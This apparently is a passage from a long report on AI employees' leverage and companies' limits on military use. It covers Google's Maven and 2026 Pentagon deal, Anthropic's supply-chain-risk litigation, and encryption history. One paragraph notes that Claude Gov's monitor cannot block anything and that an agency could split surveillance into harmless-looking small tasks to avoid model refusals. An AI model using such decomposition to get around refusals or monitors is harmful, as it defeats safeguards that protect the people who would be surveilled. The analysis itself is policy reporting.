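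SDI officials told the Los Angeles Times that the pledge would have no impact whatsoever. In the first months of 1986 their university branch had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals and could fund only a tenth of them. Even if half of the applicants had joined the boycott, the branch would still have had five proposals for every grant.

SDI officials wanted universities' approval as well as their labour. James Ionson, who ran the university branch, had told researchers that their participation would add prestige and make Congress more generous, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. Officials could replace an individual physicist more easily than the approval of the leading departments. The organisers argued in the pledge, which Physics Today quoted, that SDI's "political acceptance" depended on scientists taking part.

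Congress then cut the programme's 1987 budget request by about a third, from $5.35 billion to $3.5 billion, according to Physics Today. General James Abrahamson, the programme's director, had dismissed its opponents in 1985 as "only a few diehards". A year later, he said the signature drive was "having a lot of impact", according to Science for the People, a magazine sympathetic to the boycott.

That admission is better evidence than the organisers' own claims, such as Kogut's in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that they had convinced many members of Congress. But Congress had other reasons to cut the money, including sceptical technical studies and anger at the administration's new reading of the ABM Treaty, according to Scribner's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*. A congressional aide told Science for the People that he could not separate the boycott's effect from that of other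 criticism by scientists. Even after the cut, the programme's funding was more than three times the roughly $1 billion of work it had taken over in 1984. The boycott probably contributed to the cut, but nobody can say how much.

Scientists at national and industrial laboratories mostly couldn't join. They had little control over who funded their work, so for some, signing would have meant promising to resign. They wrote a letter to Congress instead. Researchers at AI companies are in much the same position.

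### What a threat to leave is worth

A simple model of the employer's decision is that management yields when:

expected cost of losing staff > value of the contract + cost of refusing the customer

The expected cost of losing staff is the number of people threatening to leave, times the chance that each would actually go, times the cost of losing one person. The cost of refusing the customer includes other business the customer might withdraw and any further retaliation. The numbers below are illustrative.

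| | Engineers, small contract | Engineers, large contract | One star, large contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| People threatening to leave | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| Chance that each would go | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Cost of each departure | $1 million | $1 million | $1.2 billion |
| Expected cost of losing staff | $40 million | $40 million | $600 million |
| Value of the contract | $15 million | $200 million | $200 million |
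| Cost of refusing the customer | $10 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Does management yield? | Yes | No | Yes |

The same 400 engineers win in one case and lose in the other, though they are just as angry and hard to replace in both. One person the company badly needs can get a result that these engineers can't.

Management can also weaken a group's threat by paying some members to stay. Suppose ten senior researchers are certain to leave if the company signs the large contract, and each departure would cost it $60 million. Losing all ten would cost $600 million, more than the $500 million cost of yielding. If three accept $15 million each to stay, the company loses $420 million from the other seven departures and pays $45 million in bonuses. The total of $465 million is less than the cost of yielding, so the company signs the contract.

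Departures put pressure on management only if they depend on its decision. A researcher who is leaving anyway for a better-paid job gives management no reason to yield. Staff can't threaten to leave over a contract they don't know about, so secrecy removes this pressure entirely. The model leaves out embarrassment in front of customers and the executives' own convictions, either of which could change the result.

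### Project Maven

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for use in selecting targets. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, and several resigned. Google's leaders at first defended the work, then decided not to renew the contract. They also published AI principles, promising not to build weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Later that year Google withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract.

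This is one of the better examples of employee pressure working. Management defended the contract at first, which suggests that it meant to keep the work, so the protest probably changed the decision. The contract was small for a company of Google's size, and the Pentagon did not punish Google for leaving, so the case is close to the first column of the table.

The protest did much less to change what the military did. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* describes Maven, a system now supplied by the software company Palantir that helps military staff identify potential targets. The AI principles were also only company policy, and the executives who adopted them could withdraw them. The employees had persuaded Google to change its decision, but neither they nor anyone outside the company had gained a right to veto the next contract.

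### From the principles to the Pentagon deal

In February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI lab, DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. According to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, he argued that the world had changed since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, that powerful models were now widely available, and that American technology companies had a duty to help defend the country. Hassabis has said that the sale agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology.

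Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets a government use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier from defence work. On 27 April, when Google was apparently close to a deal, more than 560 of its employees wrote to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could not prevent harmful uses it could not see. Two-fifths of the signers worked at DeepMind and a similar share in the cloud division. More than 18 were principals, directors or vice-presidents.

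Google signed the agreement anyway. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that it lets the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful purpose on classified networks. The agreement includes a statement that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told her that the Pentagon is not obliged to respect those limits. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use the government wants. A DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that management had never clearly told staff about the negotiations or the contract.

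### One researcher's campaign against the deal

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, who was a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team, describes trying to stop the agreement from inside the company. His account is unusually detailed, but it is only one participant's, written after he had lost, and it includes his guesses about what other people did in private.

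The campaign began in January 2026, after officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He doubted that petitions, sit-ins or even a hundred resignations by ordinary engineers would work. He thought the company depended on a few people it could hardly replace, and he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. Dean had publicly criticised the killings. In 2018 he had signed a pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons, so Turner hoped he would threaten to resign if Google agreed to a contract that allowed such weapons.

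In late February, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to accept its terms, Turner was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who leads the association and has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, agreed on stage to push for a statement against the government's coercion. The organisers promised a poll of members, and nearly everyone in the hall raised a hand in support. According to Turner, the association did not hold the poll or issue a statement. The day after the session, its interim director told him it could not act before the next day's deadline. The director later suggested that a statement was no longer needed because Anthropic had held firm.

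Russell had said all along that he would act only if time allowed, and a new association might reasonably hesitate to confront a government at two days' notice. But these reasons would not explain why Turner's requests for private introductions to Google executives went unanswered, by his account, over the following two months. Russell and other prominent researchers had signed a call for international limits on such weapons only five months earlier, so they evidently found it easier to agree on a general principle than to oppose a particular government.

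At Google, Turner wrote a letter to Dean asking for the same limits that Anthropic wanted. To find signers, he posted about the Pentagon's demands in an internal discussion channel and privately approached colleagues who reacted to the post with a heart. In March he signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government and recruited other signers, including Dean. He says he was responsible for eight of the 18 signatures from DeepMind. Dean's signature was the most striking because he was a senior executive taking a public position that Google had avoided.

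On 18 March the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. They remembered that the company had backed out of Maven in 2018, and the signatures on the brief made them worry that it might do so again. Turner takes some credit for their reluctance, and the reporting supports him, although it doesn't show how much the brief mattered compared with the memory of Maven. The hesitation lasted only a few weeks. It might have encouraged Google to accept looser terms to show that it was reliable, but there is no public evidence of this.

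Turner wanted Dean to have something specific to ask for, so he took holiday time to write a 25-page framework for government contracts, with advice from specialists in military and surveillance law. It ruled out choosing targets without human control and profiling people indiscriminately, but allowed uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division. Management could overrule the body but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI staff, and could dissolve the body only with notice and after disclosing any unresolved breaches. To make the plan easier to accept, Turner capped the delay to any contract at ten days.

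This addressed the main weakness of the 2018 principles, which was that management could withdraw them at will. It would have made it harder for Google to abandon a promise quietly, though it would not have given anyone outside the company a veto.

Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea. Turner then messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. Some of their junior colleagues liked it but warned that a decision would take months, and the two senior staff never answered him. In late April, Turner learned from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. that Google had signed. He left on 9 June.

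Turner reached more senior people than most researchers could. Of the five steps from access to lasting change, he achieved access to Google's leadership and may have changed some beliefs at the Pentagon, but he did not change Google's decision. He concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that another company would have supplied models instead. He still wanted Google to refuse, partly because he hoped that several companies refusing together would be hard to punish.

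He also thinks Dean could have stopped the deal, and infers from the lack of binding terms that Dean never threatened to resign. That inference is weak, because Dean might have made the threat and failed. Pichai might not have believed him, or might have thought that refusing the Pentagon would do even more harm than losing him.

### The case for a seat at the table

Hassabis has said he stayed after similar disappointments so that he would be "at the table" when a safety question came up. He had tried to set up safeguards for DeepMind that did not depend on trusting anyone. One was a partly independent structure, which Pichai rejected. Hassabis then decided to build trust with Google's leaders.

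An insider can stop things that outsiders never hear about. Turner acknowledges that Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review. Dean's support for Anthropic also carried weight with the Pentagon because he still worked at Google. If everyone with scruples resigned, fewer people inside the company would resist the next contract. This is Albert Hirschman's point that exit (leaving an organization) weakens voice (objecting from within).

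Turner replies that the Pentagon deal was about as clear a test as Gemini's staff will ever face, and that they won no binding concession. He accepts that Hassabis may have averted something worse, but thinks Google's terms were close to the worst he could have imagined. He also argues that people who sign a pledge and stay after their company appears to break it teach everyone to ignore their next pledge.

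The reply is persuasive about this contract but less so as a general case against staying, because the drone decision suggests that internal review sometimes works when the harmful use is obvious in advance. A contract for classified work hides the use, so researchers who stay have nothing specific to object to. They have to secure limits before the company signs, since they may never learn what the customer does afterwards.

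Turner doesn't recommend mass resignation either. He wants binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that managers cannot quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation.

### Four letters and several departures

Staff at AI companies signed at least four letters in 2026, and the counts are easy to mix up. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* distinguishes the two from February. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* mentions a joint letter from Google and OpenAI staff in March and an unrelated one in July. The March letter is presumably the February open letter with more signatures.

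| Letter | Demand | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Google staff to Dean, February | Adopt Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | More than 100, in The Decoder; about 250 by Turner's count |
| "We will not be divided", OpenAI and Google staff, February | Company leaders should together refuse domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight | About 225 at first; nearly 1,000 by March, in Clubic |
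| Google staff to Pichai, April | Refuse all classified work | More than 560 when sent, in The Irish Times; about 1,000 by early May, according to a researcher who spoke to Nolan |
| Staff at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, July | Slow down AI development collectively | More than 1,200, in Clubic |

Many people probably signed more than one, so adding the totals would exaggerate the number of dissenters. The April letter is the closest equivalent to the Maven petition. Even on the higher count, it drew about a quarter as many signatures, although the company was larger by then. Its demand was also greater, since rejecting every classified contract would cost Google much more than giving up one project. Turner signed it, although he thought the demand was too broad.

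Dean left Google in August 2026, on the same day that Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman. No public evidence connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge but acknowledged that the reason is unknown. Other prominent researchers had left that summer for OpenAI and Anthropic. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports that employees gave ordinary reasons for the exits, including aggressive recruiting, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to own shares in a rival before it went public.

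Two later resignations were explicitly about military work. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, resigned in early October. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that he considered Google's oversight too weak for classified deployment. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned later that month over contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped working in April, the day after the Pentagon deal became public, by combining sick leave and holiday.

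The two resignations didn't change the deal, but they led to a smaller concession. Both researchers revealed that their contracts forbade them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. Dozens of colleagues protested on an internal platform, and on 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Google then dropped the restriction on former employees from new contracts but left existing ones unchanged. By December it was looking at amending those too. Kirsch had complained about the clause in a formal internal disclosure in September and says that nothing happened, so publicity seems to have made the difference. Google also lost very little by giving up the clause, whereas it could have lost a great deal by giving up the Pentagon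 deal.

### Why the leverage shrank

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that layoffs across the industry had weakened workers' position. That is plausible for Google's engineers in general, since people who fear dismissal are less likely to sign a petition or credibly threaten to leave. It fits DeepMind less well, because *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the lab has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing people. Google has also been paying some researchers large bonuses to stay, which it would not do if it could easily replace them.

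Laura Nolan also said that Google learned from Maven to restrict internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. This made organising harder, and some employees had not heard of the April letter. Turner still says he gathered about 250 signatures for the letter to Dean within a day or two, mostly by following up on reactions in a channel that still existed. The lack of information about the contract was probably a bigger obstacle, because a petition has the best chance of succeeding before the company signs.

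By April, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted similar terms, and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also agreed to them. Google's managers could therefore tell employees that a refusal would not keep AI out of classified systems. The Pentagon could find other suppliers in 2018 too, as it eventually did for Maven. The bigger change was that refusing had become riskier. The designation of Anthropic showed that the government might punish a company that refused, and Google had many other government contracts and antitrust cases to worry about. This moves Google from the first column of the illustrative table to the second, where the same threat from the same engineers no longer works.

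This seems to be the best explanation for why Google's leaders gave in to staff in 2018 but not in 2026, though nobody outside the company has seen how they weighed the decision. It can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's leaders faced the same threat first and still refused. OpenAI's leaders, who had signed a deal, made some concessions after staff objected and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the "sloppy" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Google faced less public anger, so its employees had little outside support.

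Automation may weaken researchers' leverage more in future than it did in April. Laura Nolan thinks technology companies hope that AI will replace some of their engineers, and a DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that shrinking headcounts already made protest harder. Researchers with scarce skills still have leverage, as the retention bonuses show, but they may lose it as AI systems take over more of their work.

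Some DeepMind staff want to turn their leverage into formal rights before that happens. Employees in London started a union drive in May, and Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily. On 12 November two unions asked a government arbitration body to allow a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which draws on a report in WIRED. Recognition would cover about 1,000 staff by that article's count, or 1,200 by Steinhorn's. The organisers want employees to be able to refuse projects on ethical grounds, including work on technology for indiscriminate killing or surveillance.

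A union would strengthen employees' position. It could threaten a strike, which would harm the company without anyone having to resign. If management bought off a few members, that would weaken a group of a thousand less than a group of ten. A union could also negotiate a contractual right to refuse work, which would last longer than a company principle because managers could not remove it on their own.

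Management argues that the union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holidays, and British law partly supports this. An employer legally compelled to recognise a union has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but anything further needs the employer's agreement. Even if the union won the ballot, it would still have to persuade Google to negotiate over military work.

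## Companies that restrict how governments use their models

The Google employees who wrote to Jeff Dean wanted their company to follow Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without conditions. A company can keep a government as a customer while refusing particular jobs by setting use restrictions, which are contract terms or model safeguards that rule out certain uses. Anthropic's executives had already decided to refuse, so the dispute shows what happens once a company's leaders support such restrictions.

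### What a restriction can do on a classified network

Anthropic's lawsuits made many technical details public. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow certain values, which leads it to decline some requests. Separate safeguards monitor for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a contractual usage policy.

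Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, lacks most of this protection. It has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores. Once the model is on a military network, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. The company can supply a new version, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test that version first, and the Pentagon decides when to install it.

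The usage policy is therefore "purely contractual", in Lin's words. If an official used Claude Gov to profile protest organisers, Anthropic would probably learn of it only through a leak or a lawsuit. The model might refuse, as the commercial version did in 2025 when staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent it prompts about their work. But training a model to refuse is a crude way to enforce a contract, because an agency could divide a surveillance project into thousands of small tasks, such as matching two addresses or summarising a travel record, and each would look like ordinary office work.

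Because the company can see so little, the wording of the contract matters. Three companies' terms differ in how firmly they rule out the same uses:

| | Domestic mass surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 policy for the Pentagon | Prohibited, if aimed at Americans | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited |
| OpenAI, as it described its contracts in July 2026 | "No use" | "No use" to direct such weapons |
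| Google, April 2026 | "Should not be used for" | "Should not be used for", without appropriate human oversight |

A prohibition gives the supplier a legal claim if the customer ignores it, whereas "should not" only states the parties' hopes. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's wording from a statement of principles that also rules out "high-stakes automated decisions". Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. He added that OpenAI had published less of its contract than Google had of its own, so other clauses might undo the guarantee.

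Even a firmly worded ban may not restrict a government agency. If a contract defines "mass surveillance" as surveillance that the law already forbids, banning it adds no restriction to an "all lawful uses" clause. A ban also has little force unless someone outside the agency can find out when the agency breaks it.

### From a $200 million contract to a ban

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial policy and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

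In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He made these points in months of emails with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

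Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

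The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company under two separate laws. The following day Michael emailed Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here."

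The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's Claude models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

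### Why one designation fell and the other stood

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because one of the two laws sends all challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation by 2 to 1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

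Much of the difference comes from a few words in the two statutes:

| | Section 3252, San Francisco | Section 4713, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
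| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld |

Lin held that Section 3252 covers hidden sabotage, and that a company arguing openly about a contract is not an adversary. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent to committees discussed none. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

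Katsas read "manipulate" much more broadly, so that training a model to decline certain tasks counted as manipulating its design, however good the company's reasons. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority relied instead on the company's training of the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates.

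The ruling could reach well beyond Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests that the government could now designate an ordinary software provider a supply chain risk because the provider can cut off customers who don't pay. Henderson argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

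The courts disagreed about free speech because they read the government's motive differently, not because of the statutes. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic spoke out, and the courts drew opposite conclusions from this. The D.C. Circuit majority inferred that the Pentagon did not object to the speech. Lin inferred that the Pentagon could accept Anthropic's bargaining position and was punishing the company for the publicity.

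Lin had some direct evidence. In his memo justifying the designation under Section 3252, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The dispute would probably never have arisen without the refusal, and the publicity probably made the punishment harsher.

Outside experts filed briefs in both cases. In Washington, fifteen briefs supported Anthropic, from groups including former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. One brief supported the government, which won. In San Francisco, Lin quoted a brief in which 38 people working in AI said the government's actions would discourage professional debate. But she cited it on a point the government had not disputed, so it probably didn't affect the result.

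On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the rest of the government may use it.

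### If another company says yes

Anthropic kept its two limits, but the Pentagon could look for another supplier. The effect of a refusal can be written as:

effect on the world = chance that the refusal holds × chance that no rival supplies the use

The second probability falls quickly as the number of rivals grows. The figures below are invented and assume the first company's refusal has an 80 percent chance of holding.

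| Rivals | Chance that no rival supplies the use | Chance that the refusal prevents the use |
|---|---|---|
| One, with a 50% chance of refusing | 50% | 40% |
| Five, each with a 50% chance of refusing, deciding separately | 3% | 2.5% |
| Five, each with a 90% chance of refusing, deciding separately | 59% | 47% |
| Five, with a 50% chance that they all refuse together | 50% | 40% |

With five undecided rivals, the first company's determination makes little difference. Raising the chance that its refusal holds from 80 percent to 100 percent would raise the chance that all six companies refuse from 2.5 percent to about 3 percent. An agreement among the rivals to act together would raise it from 2.5 percent to 40 percent, even if each rival were no more likely to refuse than before. This supports the staff who asked the leaders of OpenAI and Google to refuse together.

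Six suppliers other than Anthropic, including OpenAI and Google, accepted some form of "all lawful uses" clause. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude on its classified systems. The second factor in the formula was therefore close to zero for uses that were legal and allowed by at least one rival's contract.

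The formula leaves out some benefits of refusing. Moving the classified work took about seven months, and delay can be valuable if legislators use the time. A refusal can also change what rivals offer. Since the backlash against its deal, OpenAI has said that its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If those terms are binding, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had punished Anthropic for demanding, and Anthropic's refusal and the outcry that followed would deserve some of the credit. Outsiders can't tell whether the terms are binding without seeing the full contract.

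The first factor depends partly on what the government can do to a company that refuses. Anthropic had enough commercial customers to survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, and in November its shares began trading at a valuation that a CNBC interviewer put at almost $2 trillion. A small company that earned most of its money from defence would probably have given in or gone out of business.

### The June withdrawal

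The government can also pressure AI companies without using its purchasing power. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare describes the administration's new powers over model releases as a licensing system in practice.

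Kelley (2026) reports in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* that more than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter against the withdrawal. The signatories cited international competition and the need to patch vulnerabilities in computer networks. The models came back about two weeks after the report, so the letter may have helped.

Little besides the timing supports that. The government already had reasons to want the models back. In April it had been discussing cybersecurity work with Anthropic, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Mythos, a model good at finding security flaws. Officials might have relented without hearing from anyone outside. The signers' two arguments were about why the technology was useful, which was probably the best way to persuade this administration. But neither challenged the government's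 power to withdraw a model from everyone, and the government kept that power.

### Should a company have a veto?

Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but nobody elected Amodei. There are risks both in using a lawful weapon and in holding it back, since a weapon that needs human approval may fire too late to save the people it was protecting. On the constitutional question, the majority in Washington wrote that "in our Republic, it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance such risks (quoted by Stanciuc, 2026, in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

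There is also a practical case against these limits. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only brief for the government, argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing an incoming attack should not have to call a company for permission. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection, but a commander might reasonably want to know that beforehand.

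A company's veto can be a form of concentrated power. If one supplier has by far the best model, its executives can decide what armies and police forces may do, and citizens cannot vote them out or appeal their decisions. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object if a company refused to help defend an ally or to assist a lawful investigation of its own business partners. Executives can also abandon good limits, as Google's did in 2025.

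This is a strong argument against letting companies run defence policy, but a less convincing one against letting them decline to sell. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Six other suppliers were willing, so Anthropic's veto applied only to its own product. The substitution problem and the objection to a private veto therefore weaken each other. The harder it is for the government to find another supplier, the more a refusal achieves, but also the more power it gives the company over the government and the stronger the complaint that no one elected the people who made it.

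The Pentagon is only one part of the elected government, which also includes Congress, and Congress writes the laws that determine which uses are lawful. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the executive decides wherever Congress has not legislated. On a classified network, the officials who want to use the model will usually also be the first to judge whether the use is legal, and courts may never hear about it.

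Surveillance is the clearest example of a gap in the law. Legal experts told Nolan that intelligence agencies can buy commercially available data from brokers and have AI analyse it, despite laws that seem to prohibit mass surveillance of citizens. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and the USA Freedom Act of 2015 limit what the agencies may collect. But a phone app might record where its users go and sell the records to a broker, who sells them to an agency. The agency can then combine them with shopping histories and social media posts to build a profile of each person, without asking a judge.

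Cost used to limit how many people a government could profile from purchased data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency buys data on a million people and an analyst needs two hours to turn each person's records into a profile. That would take two million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 analysts. If an AI model could do it for ten cents a person, the total would be $100,000. The law would be the same, but the practical obstacle would be gone. Amodei made this point to the Pentagon, and it is the best reason for a company to refuse a use that is still legal.

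A company's refusal is still a poor substitute for a law. If Congress barred agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, no rival could lawfully supply a model for that purpose, and a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would not cover it. Elected legislators would also have made the decision, which would answer the complaint about unelected executives. Someone with access to classified systems would still have to check that the agencies obeyed.

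## Building and releasing technology that spreads power

A contract term or a law limits power only while somebody enforces it. Engineers have sometimes tried to make a capability so widely available that nobody can easily withdraw it or keep it to themselves, an approach that needs less upkeep.

Anyone who wants to withdraw a published program has to find every copy. Suppose a government has a 99 percent chance of finding and deleting any particular copy. If ten people hold copies, it has about a 90 percent chance of deleting them all. If a thousand people do, its chance is about one in 23,000. Releasing a program also undermines a monopoly, because few customers will pay much for something others give away.

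This works for things that cost almost nothing to copy, such as an algorithm, a dataset or a trained AI model. It doesn't work for computing time, which gets used up and which somebody has to keep paying for. Owning a copy of today's model also doesn't guarantee access to next year's.

### Encryption and the Clipper chip

For much of the twentieth century, governments had strong encryption almost to themselves. Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages also had to agree on a key beforehand, which was impractical for strangers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution called public-key encryption. Anyone can scramble a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can unscramble it. A year later three mathematicians at MIT devised a practical version, RSA.

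In a toy example of RSA, the owner of a key publishes the numbers 33 and 3. To send the message "4", a stranger raises 4 to the power of 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to the power of 7, the private key, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper could work out the 7 by factoring 33 into 3 times 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are far harder to factor.

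The US government treated encryption products as munitions and generally refused export licences for strong ones. In April 1993 it offered an alternative, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting police with legal authorisation listen in. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. Before a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing its serial number, an encrypted copy of the call's key, and a 16-bit checksum that the receiving chip used to verify the field. Police could use the field to recover the call's key.

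The public disliked the plan. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by advocates of strong encryption, reports that only two of the 320 comments the government received on the plan were favourable. In a poll in March 1994, 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip.

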